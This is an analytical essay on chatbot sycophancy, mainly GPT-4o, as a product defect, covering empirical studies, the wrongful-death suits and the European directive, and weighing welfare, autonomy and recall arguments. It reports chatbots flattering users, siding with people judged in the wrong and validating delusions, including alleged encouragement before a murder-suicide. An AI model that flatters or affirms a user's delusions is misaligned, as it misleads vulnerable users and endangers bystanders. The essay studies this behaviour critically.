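Both tests require a clear idea of the defect, which is sycophancy, not warmth. Warmth affects how a model addresses someone, including its tone, its attention to what the person is going through, and the care with which it delivers bad news, while sycophancy affects its judgement. One way to separate them is to keep the facts fixed and change what the user hopes to hear. A warm model may then change its tone or the order of its points, but a sycophantic model changes its verdict. For example, a reply that admires the work in the café owner's menu and then shows him that the rent turns his profit into a loss is warm without being sycophantic.

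The boundary is less clear when being kind means leaving something out. A widow might ask whether she could have done more for her husband. A model that talks about the care she gave, and doesn't list the symptoms she missed, is choosing facts to comfort her. This is still not sycophancy, because neither accuracy nor her interests require the list. Omitting it would be sycophancy if she were asking because her son now had the same symptoms.

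An adult who knows how chatbots work might ask for flattery before a job interview, telling the model to spend five minutes explaining why she is the best candidate who ever lived. She expects flattery and recognizes it, and the risk is trivial, so the reply passes both tests. But if she saves the instruction as a permanent setting and asks months later whether to stop her medication, she hasn't agreed to a flattering answer to that question. A model that gives her one has a defect, even though she chose the setting.

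The hardest case is a reply that is harmless to one person and dangerous to another. "You're noticing what everyone else has missed" is ordinary encouragement for a novelist with a plot problem, but confirmation for a man with the delusion that his mother is spying on him. Since the sentence is the same for both, the defect is the model's tendency to produce it regardless of whether the user shows signs of delusion.

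Comment i seems to excuse this, since ordinary sugar isn't defective merely because it is poison to diabetics. Unlike sugar, a chatbot receives the user's account of the spying before it answers, so a safer design can treat the two users differently and still encourage the novelist. This is an advantage over most products, where protecting a vulnerable few means changing the product for everybody. The advantage depends on how well the model recognises signs of illness and how often it mistakes a novelist for someone who is ill.

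### Whether safety costs empathy

OpenAI would have a better defence if a safer model had to be a colder one. Many protesters believed that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by running three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations, eight about mental health and six with the chatbot as a companion. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's ten messages in each, which moved from disclosure to requests for advice and then to signs of dependence. Each model went through each script five times. That produced 2,100 replies, which an automated judge (itself a language model) scored from 1 to 10 on six dimensions, including these three:

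| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.115), but those in crisis detection and advice safety almost certainly weren't (p = 0.001 or less). Some gaps were larger in individual conversations than on average. In a conversation with a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 at the second and third messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o did better on advice safety, scoring 9.68 in a conversation about panic attacks, compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini, which was more willing to advise on matters better left to a professional.

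If the scores are right, a model can become much better at noticing danger with no measurable loss of empathy. This is evidence that a safer design is feasible, though the newer model was safer in only one of the two respects. But the study has serious weaknesses as evidence about sycophancy. None of its six dimensions measures sycophancy. All three models were told to be warm, and their empathy scores were all so close to 9 that a real difference might not have shown. No clinician checked the automated scores, and Michael Keeman founded the company that sells the scoring platform.

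Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied so much. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it didn't inspire the same devotion. They attribute this to its being used mainly by developers. The protesters may instead have missed GPT-4o's approval, which the study didn't measure. In that case, the change of models preserved empathy but removed the defect that users valued. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that training for supportiveness slightly increased unwarranted agreement, which is a reason not to assume that the two can be cleanly separated.

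### The suits over GPT-4o

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, according to their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026). Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide on April 11 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI released its over-flattering update two weeks after his death, then fixed the problem by restoring the March version, presumably the one in service when he died. The suit is therefore about GPT-4o in its normal state, which OpenAI had not treated as a mistake. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely on the consumer-expectations test, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

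On February 3, 2026, a California judge combined the Raines' suit with 11 others in a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431, by an order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. Five of the eight suits in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In that request, the plaintiffs' lawyers list five features that foster dependence: "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions," persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, pressure to continue the conversation and availability at all hours.

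This bundling has advantages for the plaintiffs. Under the consumer-expectations test they often don't have to identify the exact fault, and a jury may find the five features more alarming together than any one alone. But memory and constant availability have obvious uses, and a verdict against all five together wouldn't show whether sycophancy alone makes a model defective, or what OpenAI would have to change. Later suits follow a similar pattern. Tech Justice Law's June complaint, *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), opens with claims of defective design and failure to warn, then repeats both as negligence claims.

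Some of the alleged victims never used the product. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The plaintiffs in a federal suit allege that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The executor of her estate is suing in the California proceeding. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to halt the federal suit because he doubted that the state case would resolve it. In Edelson PC's *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o never to say no and that the model fed her stalker's delusions. OpenAI called her notice of abuse "extremely serious and troubling", according to Bloomberg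 Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, but she says the company did nothing further.

OpenAI's first defence is that product liability doesn't apply to ChatGPT because it is a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The companion-app company Character.AI made the same argument in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a Florida case over a teenager's suicide. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the company also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as it protects films and video games. The judge was not prepared to accept the free-speech defence at that early stage, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) discusses. In May 2025 she let the design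 claims proceed but left open whether the chatbot was a product, and the case settled before she reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

OpenAI also disputes that it caused the harm. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and pointed out that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Misuse is a weak defence in California if the company could have foreseen it, since Tobriner held that a design must be safe for foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. A distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot seems easy to foresee, but a particular crime is harder to predict. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's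 Crimes*.

Another possible defence is Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies. It has not always protected even social media companies. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge rejected the defence and sent three cases over young users' mental health towards trial. In March 2026, plaintiffs won verdicts in New Mexico and California over harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those plaintiffs also complained about features that kept users coming back.

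In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in the California proceeding, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more private plaintiffs sued OpenAI on October 14, the same day as eight state attorneys general, and that the private plaintiffs' lawyers expect their suits to join the proceeding. One of these suits is over the death of Mathias Habib, who was 15 and had no history of mental illness, according to his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). None of these steps decides whether GPT-4o's design was defective.

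### The European directive

In the European Union, it will soon be much harder to argue that a chatbot is only a service. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, defines software as a product, even when it runs in the cloud. The directive doesn't treat mere information as a product, so a company may still argue that a harmful reply was information. The directive won't affect GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT ten months before the rules start to apply, but it will affect the model's successors.

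Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect". For a defect that users value, this is a better standard than comment i, because a court can decide that people are entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect. The court must also consider foreseeable use and the needs of the people the product is meant for. The directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a user who suffered a delusional episode without physical injury could claim compensation. The court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, though the company can rebut the presumption.

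Courts must also take account of any recall, whether an authority ordered it or the company chose it. This gives companies a reason to avoid calling a withdrawal a recall. A claimant has less to cite if a company retires a model to simplify its menu than if it recalls the model for sycophancy.

### The objection from paternalism

All of this can look like a way of overruling people's tastes. Comment i left adults free to buy whiskey because they know what it does, and the objection is that someone who likes being flattered deserves the same respect. Under the risk-utility test, a jury weighs her enjoyment against other people's injuries and may find the trait she likes defective. The weighing is also lopsided, because jurors hear from a bereaved family but not from the thousands who found the same model a comfort. And because the product is conversation, a verdict could determine which opinions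 a machine may give an adult who asks for them.

The usual answer is that a choice deserves this respect only if the person can see what she is choosing. Comment i grouped tobacco with whiskey in 1965, when cigarette makers were publicly disputing dangers they acknowledged in private, so smokers knew less than the comment implied. Users can't easily see the danger of a sycophantic answer either, because it looks the same as an honest one. But this argument works only while the danger is hidden, so a company that offered flattery as a clearly labelled option, to adults who understood it, would have a good response.

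Labels don't protect bystanders such as Suzanne Adams or the woman whom a ChatGPT user stalked. They did not choose the model, and no user can accept a risk on their behalf. Tobriner expressly included bystanders among the people for whom a design must be safe. Such cases may be rare and don't justify removing every flattering persona, but they do justify requiring a model to stop agreeing when a user describes a plot against him and names the person he believes is behind it, however much he wants the model to continue.

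## Whether users' preference shows that the trait is good for them

One argument against recalling a model like GPT-4o is that users choose the flattering model, people usually choose what benefits them, and so removing it makes them worse off. Economists reason this way about most products, inferring what something is worth to a person from what she picks or pays for, because she knows her own circumstances better than an official does. If the argument holds for sycophancy, a recall could be justified only by harm to other people, not by the users' own good.

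### How many users choose flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 American adults each describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three versions of GPT-4o, labelled only A, B and C. A sycophantic version supported the user's view, a neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. All three had the same instructions on tone. Asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the one third expected from random choice.

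People who chose the flattering model were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. So they liked how the conversation felt and weren't, on the whole, mistaking flattery for good advice.

The other 45.4 per cent preferred a version that didn't take their side. A company would deny a little over half of these people their first choice by withdrawing the sycophantic version, and the rest by making it the default. People also had only three exchanges with each version, and OpenAI suspected after its April 2025 update that reactions to a model change over time. But in a longer trial by the same research team, people felt more understood by the sycophantic version as the weeks went on, so its appeal doesn't necessarily wear off.

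Users don't seem to want ever more sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be chance. All three differences are tiny. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found roughly the level of sycophancy users like best.

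Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, got a similar result with 200 people who discussed policy questions such as a four-day week. Participants rated two deliberately sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini no higher than the model without special instructions. That model already agreed with users' stated views in 72 to 80 per cent of test questions, whereas an even-handed model would agree in 50 per cent. But participants gave lower ratings to a version told to put accuracy first. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, though it was also told to be respectful. The instructions changed tone and agreement together, so participants may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its opinions.

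Users therefore do choose the trait, but the majority is narrow, at least for personal advice, and those users want about as much agreement as ordinary models already give.

### What flattery does to judgement

Whether the choice benefits the people who make it is a separate question. The best-known evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March. They measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the figure was 48 per cent. (The human rate on those requests was 39 per cent, and the paper's chart suggests that the gap is in percentage points, which would put the models close to 90 per cent.) They also tested the models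 on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases.

Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the same forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that they were in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make changes. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared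 with three quarters of the others.

Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies as 9 to 15 per cent better in quality, trusted the model more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it. This counts against treating preference as a sign of benefit, because the replies they preferred made them less willing to mend a quarrel. Neither a warmer or cooler style nor being told that the advice came from a person significantly changed their judgement of the dispute.

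In a July letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human comparison. He pointed out that people flatter each other too, so strangers' verdicts on Reddit may be harsher than what a user would hear from friends, according to Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. In their response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues conceded that no single human baseline is right, because people use one chatbot as adviser, editor and assistant. They defended their own baseline by arguing that users often take a chatbot for a neutral outsider, and said that paid online raters gave a similar result. They left open what friends would have said. Meng's criticism applies to the comparison between sycophantic models and people, but not to the three experiments, which compare one chatbot's replies with another's.

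Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the experiments, which compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people contrite rather than flattery making them stubborn. It is also unclear whether the people in the live conversations were worse off. Nobody checked who was at fault in their 800 private quarrels, and someone who did nothing wrong loses nothing by declining to apologise. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some grounds for calling the flattered participants mistaken, but they had no real relationship at stake.

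Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence on the other side. They asked participants which way they were leaning before each decision, and had a comparison group decide without a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by their measure, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it moved people's choices away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and made their answers more accurate where there was a right answer. A user who leans one way has presumably already thought of the arguments on that side, so even a few on the other side can be new to her. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite effect.

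The more sycophantic chatbot lost this advantage, and people who used it ended up about as close to their initial leanings as people who had talked to no one. It also left them more certain of their choices than the ordinary chatbot did, though it apparently corrected fewer of their errors. Participants rated it slightly lower, so in these tasks they preferred the chatbot that was better for them. Users may be able to judge an adviser fairly on a sum or an investment, but not one who takes their side against a sister, because they enjoy being told they are right. Conlon and Schwardmann allow that flattery could do more damage where people's self-image is involved.

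The preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed are inconsistent on whether people become warier of agreement as the stakes rise. It would be reassuring if they did. Among public voters on Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 percentage points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 points when a lot did. Among Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were rating answers in a simulated role, it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9.

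### Three weeks of flattering advice

A single conversation may matter little if friends correct the user afterwards, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for effects that build up. They recruited a sample of 1,364 people that matched the American population on age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned them to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which the user was thinking of doing something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that approval could do real harm.

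At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, and the neutral group at 5.70. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered small. The sycophantic group was also slightly closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family when they wanted advice. Much of the fall in satisfaction seemed to come from comparison. The flattered participants felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, which may have made their own friends look worse. Three smaller studies in the same paper fit this account. In one, with 592 people, participants who had just had a sycophantic conversation expected that making a friend or relative understand the same problem would take slightly more effort.

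More outcomes stayed the same than changed. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people, felt about as well understood by them, and had the same intellectual humility scores and similar mood. The researchers had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so it wasn't one of the outcomes the trial set out to test. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects add up across hundreds of millions of users. The arithmetic is correct, but researchers should replicate the finding before anyone extrapolates it to that many people.

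Participants consistently felt better after a sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one, but the researchers detected no lasting benefit, and participants may have been slightly harmed. These results do not support the claim that people choose what benefits them, but they also do not show that the choice seriously harms them.

### What users would lose

Even if flattery benefited users, removing it would make them worse off only if the replacement were worse for them. The trial suggests that with a neutral replacement, users would enjoy individual conversations less and feel less understood, but their mood three weeks later would probably be about the same.

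People may also like the replacement better for reasons unrelated to flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann used both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 without telling participants which was which. Participants found GPT-5.2 more useful and enjoyable, and were about five percentage points more likely to want it again. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people drafted emails and revised them with a chatbot's feedback. The final emails were about equally good whether the chatbot flattered people or put accuracy first, although routine emails may be too easy to reveal a difference.

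However, these participants were paid to use a model that was new to them, and none was attached to it. Someone who has confided in GPT-4o for a year could lose a companion as well as a style of reply. The distress that followed Replika's update is better evidence of that loss than any of these trials. The claim that removal makes people worse off is therefore most plausible for devoted existing users and least plausible for people who have not started using the model.

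### Internality, externality and collective trap

A person's free choice can fail to show what is good for her. One reason is what economists call an internality, a cost that the choice imposes on her later and that she did not weigh when choosing. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) reports a case from Reddit in which ChatGPT's praise convinced a user that a project would succeed. After learning that such praise was routine, the user lost all motivation and gave the project up. The user had enjoyed the praise and would presumably have given it a thumbs-up at the time.

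Internalities are hard to measure because the choice itself looks the same with or without one. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song measured them for social media by letting people set limits on their own future screen time. Use fell substantially, which suggests that people had been using their phones more than they wanted, and the economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on flattery. Some users do choose to restrain it. By Noshin and colleagues' rough word count, about 8 per cent of the Reddit discussion they collected concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic. But people may write such instructions because flattery bores them rather than because they fear giving in to it.

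An externality is a harm that a choice imposes on other people. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured something close to one, because a quarrel affects more than the person using the chatbot. If a man's chatbot persuades him that he owes his sister no apology, she bears part of the harm, but he doesn't consider her interests when he decides whether to use it again. His satisfaction wouldn't show whether she was better off, even if he foresaw every consequence for himself.

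A collective trap is a product that people keep using because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. A student who quits Instagram while her friends stay misses what they arrange there, so she would want payment to quit. The usual measure of consumer welfare counts that payment as Instagram's value to her. But part of the payment only compensates her for being left out, a problem Instagram created. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which college students had real money at stake. They found that TikTok and Instagram had positive value on the usual measure, but negative value when the measure included harm to non-users.

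The comparison with sycophantic chatbots is weak. Someone who gives up GPT-4o while others keep using it is not shut out of anything, and its devoted users plainly did not want it to stop existing. A trap could form more slowly if people took their troubles to chatbots, leaving their friends with fewer people to confide in, and those friends then turned to chatbots too. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt less need to talk a problem over with anyone else after a sycophantic conversation. But their three-week trial found no drop in time spent with others, so the idea remains a conjecture.

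### An invented calculation

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much these hidden costs matter. Suppose a flattering model has 1,000 users, and each would pay $10 a month to keep it instead of switching to an honest model with the same manners. The flattery is then worth $120 a year to each user. Suppose also that each year 20 users make a bad decision that the honest model would have prevented, such as leaving a job for a hopeless business, and each loses $2,000. The internality then averages $40 per user. If another effect of the flattery is that 25 users a year prolong a quarrel they would otherwise have settled, at a cost of $1,000 to the other person, the externality averages $25 per user.

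The net value per user is the benefit minus both costs, or W = b − i − e. Here it is 120 − 40 − 25 = $55 a year, so a recall would do more harm than good. If a bad decision costs $5,000 instead, the internality rises to $100 and the net value falls to −$5.

| Net value per user per year | No harm to others | Harm to others of $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decision costs $2,000 | $80 | $55 |
| Bad decision costs $5,000 | $20 | −$5 |

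The answer depends on harm to others in the bottom row and on the size of the delayed harm in the right-hand column. The users are equally happy in all four cases and would sign the same petition.

The subtraction is valid only if users overlooked the bad decisions when they named $10 a month. If they had already allowed for that risk, subtracting the $40 would count it twice. The benefit of keeping the flattering model also depends on how much users like the honest one that would replace it. If they would pay only $3 a month to keep the flattering model, the benefit falls to $36 a year and a recall helps even in the mildest case.

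Deaths could outweigh everything else in the table. If the flattering model caused one extra death a year for every million users, and each death counted as a loss of $10 million, the cost would be $10 per user and no figure in the table would change sign. At one extra death per 100,000 users, the cost would be $100 per user and every figure would be negative. Nobody knows the true rate to within a factor of ten, so we can't yet calculate whether GPT-4o's value was positive or negative. Anyone who infers from the petitions that it was positive is assuming that i and e are small, and the petitions contain no information about either.

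### The objection from autonomy

A defender of GPT-4o can accept all of this and still oppose a recall. Adults are entitled to choose things that are bad for them, such as smoking, consulting astrologers or returning to unsuitable partners. They may also keep friends who always take their side, and no one would let an official replace those friends with more balanced ones. Few matters are more private than whom a person confides in and how she likes to be answered. If autonomy protects any choice, it should protect this one, even if the calculation came out at −$5 or much worse. The harms that researchers have measured in ordinary users are also slight. A loss of a fifth of a point in social satisfaction, for example, is less than people risk when they move to a new city.

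Some users also report relief. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from ChatGPT's Reddit forum in the second half of 2025. By their automated estimate, positive feeling about sycophancy and similar behaviour made up just under 10 per cent of the discussion, as did serious concern. Users credited the model's validation with helping them recognise abuse, manage autistic meltdowns and get through mental health crises, and a few said it had saved their lives. Many of the people who valued it had suffered trauma, had low self-esteem or had nobody else to talk to. One user, who described working in mental wellness and having supported many people with severe depression, called GPT-4o's replies an act of healing. Another defended a woman going through a divorce whom ChatGPT had comforted but never challenged, arguing that outsiders couldn't know what she needed.

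Some of these people knew that the model flattered them and wanted it to, and a few cited the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who held that a therapist should accept the client unconditionally. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Their evidence comes from forum posts, so it can't establish that the model caused the recoveries, or how many people got worse and posted nothing. But a person's own account of what helped her deserves some weight, and no trial has tested flattery on people in her position.

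The usual reply is, again, that users can't see what they are choosing. John Stuart Mill, the philosopher most often quoted in defence of such freedom, allowed in *On Liberty* (1859) that a passer-by may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the one experiment that measured it, those who thought their adviser more objective were swayed more. They resemble the man on the bridge, but Mill's example permits force only where a warning is impossible, and a company can warn its users at any time. Ibrahim and colleagues list whether warnings about flattery change what people choose as a question for future research.

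A better reply is that much of the relief may not depend on sycophancy. A woman who learns from a chatbot that her husband's behaviour is abusive, and that she isn't to blame, has received a correct answer. An honest model could give her the same answer as kindly, and a recall aimed at unwarranted agreement would not affect that answer. This applies to many of the Reddit examples, but not all. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their sycophantic and neutral versions the same instructions on tone, and people still felt better understood by the version that agreed with them. Some comfort evidently comes from the agreement itself, so removing the agreement would remove that comfort too.

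One can also argue that flattery undermines the capacity that autonomy is meant to protect. A person who asks for a second opinion and gets her own back, presented as independent advice, is less able to run her life than before. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the small minority of conversations with the potential to disempower them, meaning roughly that the chatbot might displace their own judgement. According to the study, the ratings may reflect short-term tastes that users would later regret, or a lasting human wish to defer to someone. If the wish is lasting, overriding it in the name of autonomy is rather strange, because deferring is then the user's own choice.

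Autonomy gives no one a right to impose risks on others, so the autonomy objection can't protect a model that encourages a man's delusions about his mother. The objection is stronger when the harm is smaller. Friends have always told people that they needn't apologise, and no government has tried to stop them. If a model gives the same advice, a sister who never gets her apology has a grievance, but it would hardly justify taking the model away from everybody else. Harm to others justifies a recall only if it is grave, or common enough to be grave in total.

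The objection also applies mainly to governments. A user's freedom to choose a flattering model does not oblige OpenAI to keep making one, just as a reader's love of a newspaper column does not oblige the editor to keep printing it. When the company withdraws a model because it thinks the model does harm, users can fairly complain about broken promises and short notice, and they can look for another supplier. A government ban on any company supplying such a model would restrict users' liberty, and would need much stronger evidence than a small effect on the average user.

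## Who gains and who loses from a recall

A justified recall may never happen, because someone has to press for it. The people who would gain most from withdrawing a flattering model are poorly placed to press for a recall, and some of those who would lose are unusually determined to keep the model.

### Concentrated and dispersed interests

The economist Mancur Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) summarises his explanation of why people with a common interest often do nothing about it. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who didn't contribute. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of her own effort, and in a group of a million she gets a millionth. Small groups can therefore organise, while large ones usually stay unorganised, or "latent", unless they have selective incentives, which are rewards or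 penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Olson points out that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them. A big company doesn't have this problem on a question that affects it alone, because it is then what *The Logic of Collective Action* calls a "group of one" and keeps the whole benefit of its lobbying.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policy changes by whether their costs and benefits fall heavily on a few people or lightly on many, as Gustavsson (1980) explains in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*. If a few people benefit and the costs are spread widely, the few lobby for the policy and hardly anyone else notices the cost. Wilson called this client politics, and *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives spending on rivers and harbours as a case. Closing a tax loophole instead imposes costs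 on a few people, who know they will lose, and benefits many, who barely notice. It happens only if someone takes up the cause of those who benefit, so Wilson called it entrepreneurial politics. If costs and benefits both fall on small groups, those groups organise and fight each other because both have a lot at stake, and if both are spread widely, the question goes to the general public because nobody does.

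An ordinary car recall belongs with the tax loophole. The manufacturer pays, and many drivers each become slightly safer. With a flattering model, the positions are less tidy:

| Party | What a recall would mean | Place on Wilson's grid |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Lost subscriptions, but less liability later | Concentrated cost, partly offset |
| Devoted users | Loss of a companion or a working partner | Concentrated cost |
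| Ordinary users | Slightly less pleasant conversations, perhaps better advice | Dispersed, small either way |
| People harmed | Injuries and deaths that don't happen | Huge benefit for each, but dispersed because nobody knows who they will be |
| Rivals | New customers, but a precedent for recalling their own models | Concentrated, could go either way |

When users value the harmful trait, the most committed of them lose from a recall, along with the company. This is unusual, since drivers with faulty brakes gain from having them fixed. These users are also much better advocates than the company, because they can describe a personal loss rather than lost revenue. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. "Getting rid of it is evil," he said, in the account that To Vima republished. GPT-4o's users fought OpenAI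 because OpenAI was removing the model. If a regulator had ordered the removal against OpenAI's wishes, the users and the company would probably have been on the same side.

Olson's theory doesn't fully explain the protest. Fortune (2026) put GPT-4o's remaining daily users at about 100,000, far too many to be a small group. But posting takes almost no effort, each user stood to lose a lot, and those who take part find sympathy and company in an online forum. Olson counts such social rewards as selective incentives, at least in small groups and federations of small groups. Most users still seem not to have taken part. The petition drew about 20,000 signatures, which is only about a fifth of Fortune's figure even if nobody signed twice.

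### People who can't campaign

Some of the people harmed by a flattering model have died, and others have an illness that keeps them from seeing the harm. Etienne Brisson, who founded a support group called the Human Line Project, told the Journal that many people were "still in their delusion". A man who has recovered may be too ashamed to describe what he believed, and someone who left a good job on the model's encouragement may blame bad luck for the result. Even those who speak out gain little from a recall, because it comes too late for them. It protects the people the model would have harmed next, who don't yet know they are at risk.

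The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of which involve GPT-4o. These cases can't establish that GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models, because it was ChatGPT's default for well over a year and the cases come from people who found the group. They are also far fewer than the tens of thousands of public posts in the model's favour.

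Lawsuits partly solve the problem that Olson described. Damages go only to those who sue, which gives injured people a selective incentive to act, and a lawyer who takes a share of the damages has a reason to look for clients. This makes the lawyer something like Wilson's entrepreneur. But the lawyer needs clients who know what caused their injury, and will prefer to take one case over a death than a hundred over damaged marriages.

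### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"), and that loyalty affects which they choose. Wu adds that switching costs can make it difficult to leave an online service. A devoted GPT-4o user can cancel her subscription, but that won't let her keep using GPT-4o, so she is left with complaining.

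Users who cared less could easily switch to another model, so the protest probably lost its moderate members first. This could make a movement sound more determined as it shrinks, and a company that judged it by tone alone would overestimate the danger.

Complaints have the most force when users might cancel. OpenAI had reason to worry about cancellations in general. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the company had missed its targets for users and sales and still had trouble keeping subscribers. But the report links the missed sales to Anthropic's gains in coding and business markets, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4o's users were leaving in numbers that mattered.

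### The company's calculation

Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, studied recalls by the six largest carmakers between 1980 and 1998. In the model behind their study, a manufacturer recalls a car voluntarily only if

r × G(p) ≤ q × p

Here p is the chance that a car will fail, r is the cost of repairing one, G(p) is the share of owners who would bring their cars in, and q is the chance that the company will still be solvent when the claims arrive. One failure costs the company 1 unit. The left side is the expected repair bill per car sold, and the right side is the expected liability per car if the company does nothing. A company close to bankruptcy has a low q, so it is tempted to wait.

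Two things change when the product is a hosted model with a defect that users value. The repair may be cheap, but it drives customers away. The company also pays only for harm that somebody traces to the model, whereas Rupp and Taylor assume that it compensates every failure in full. An invented example shows how much this matters.

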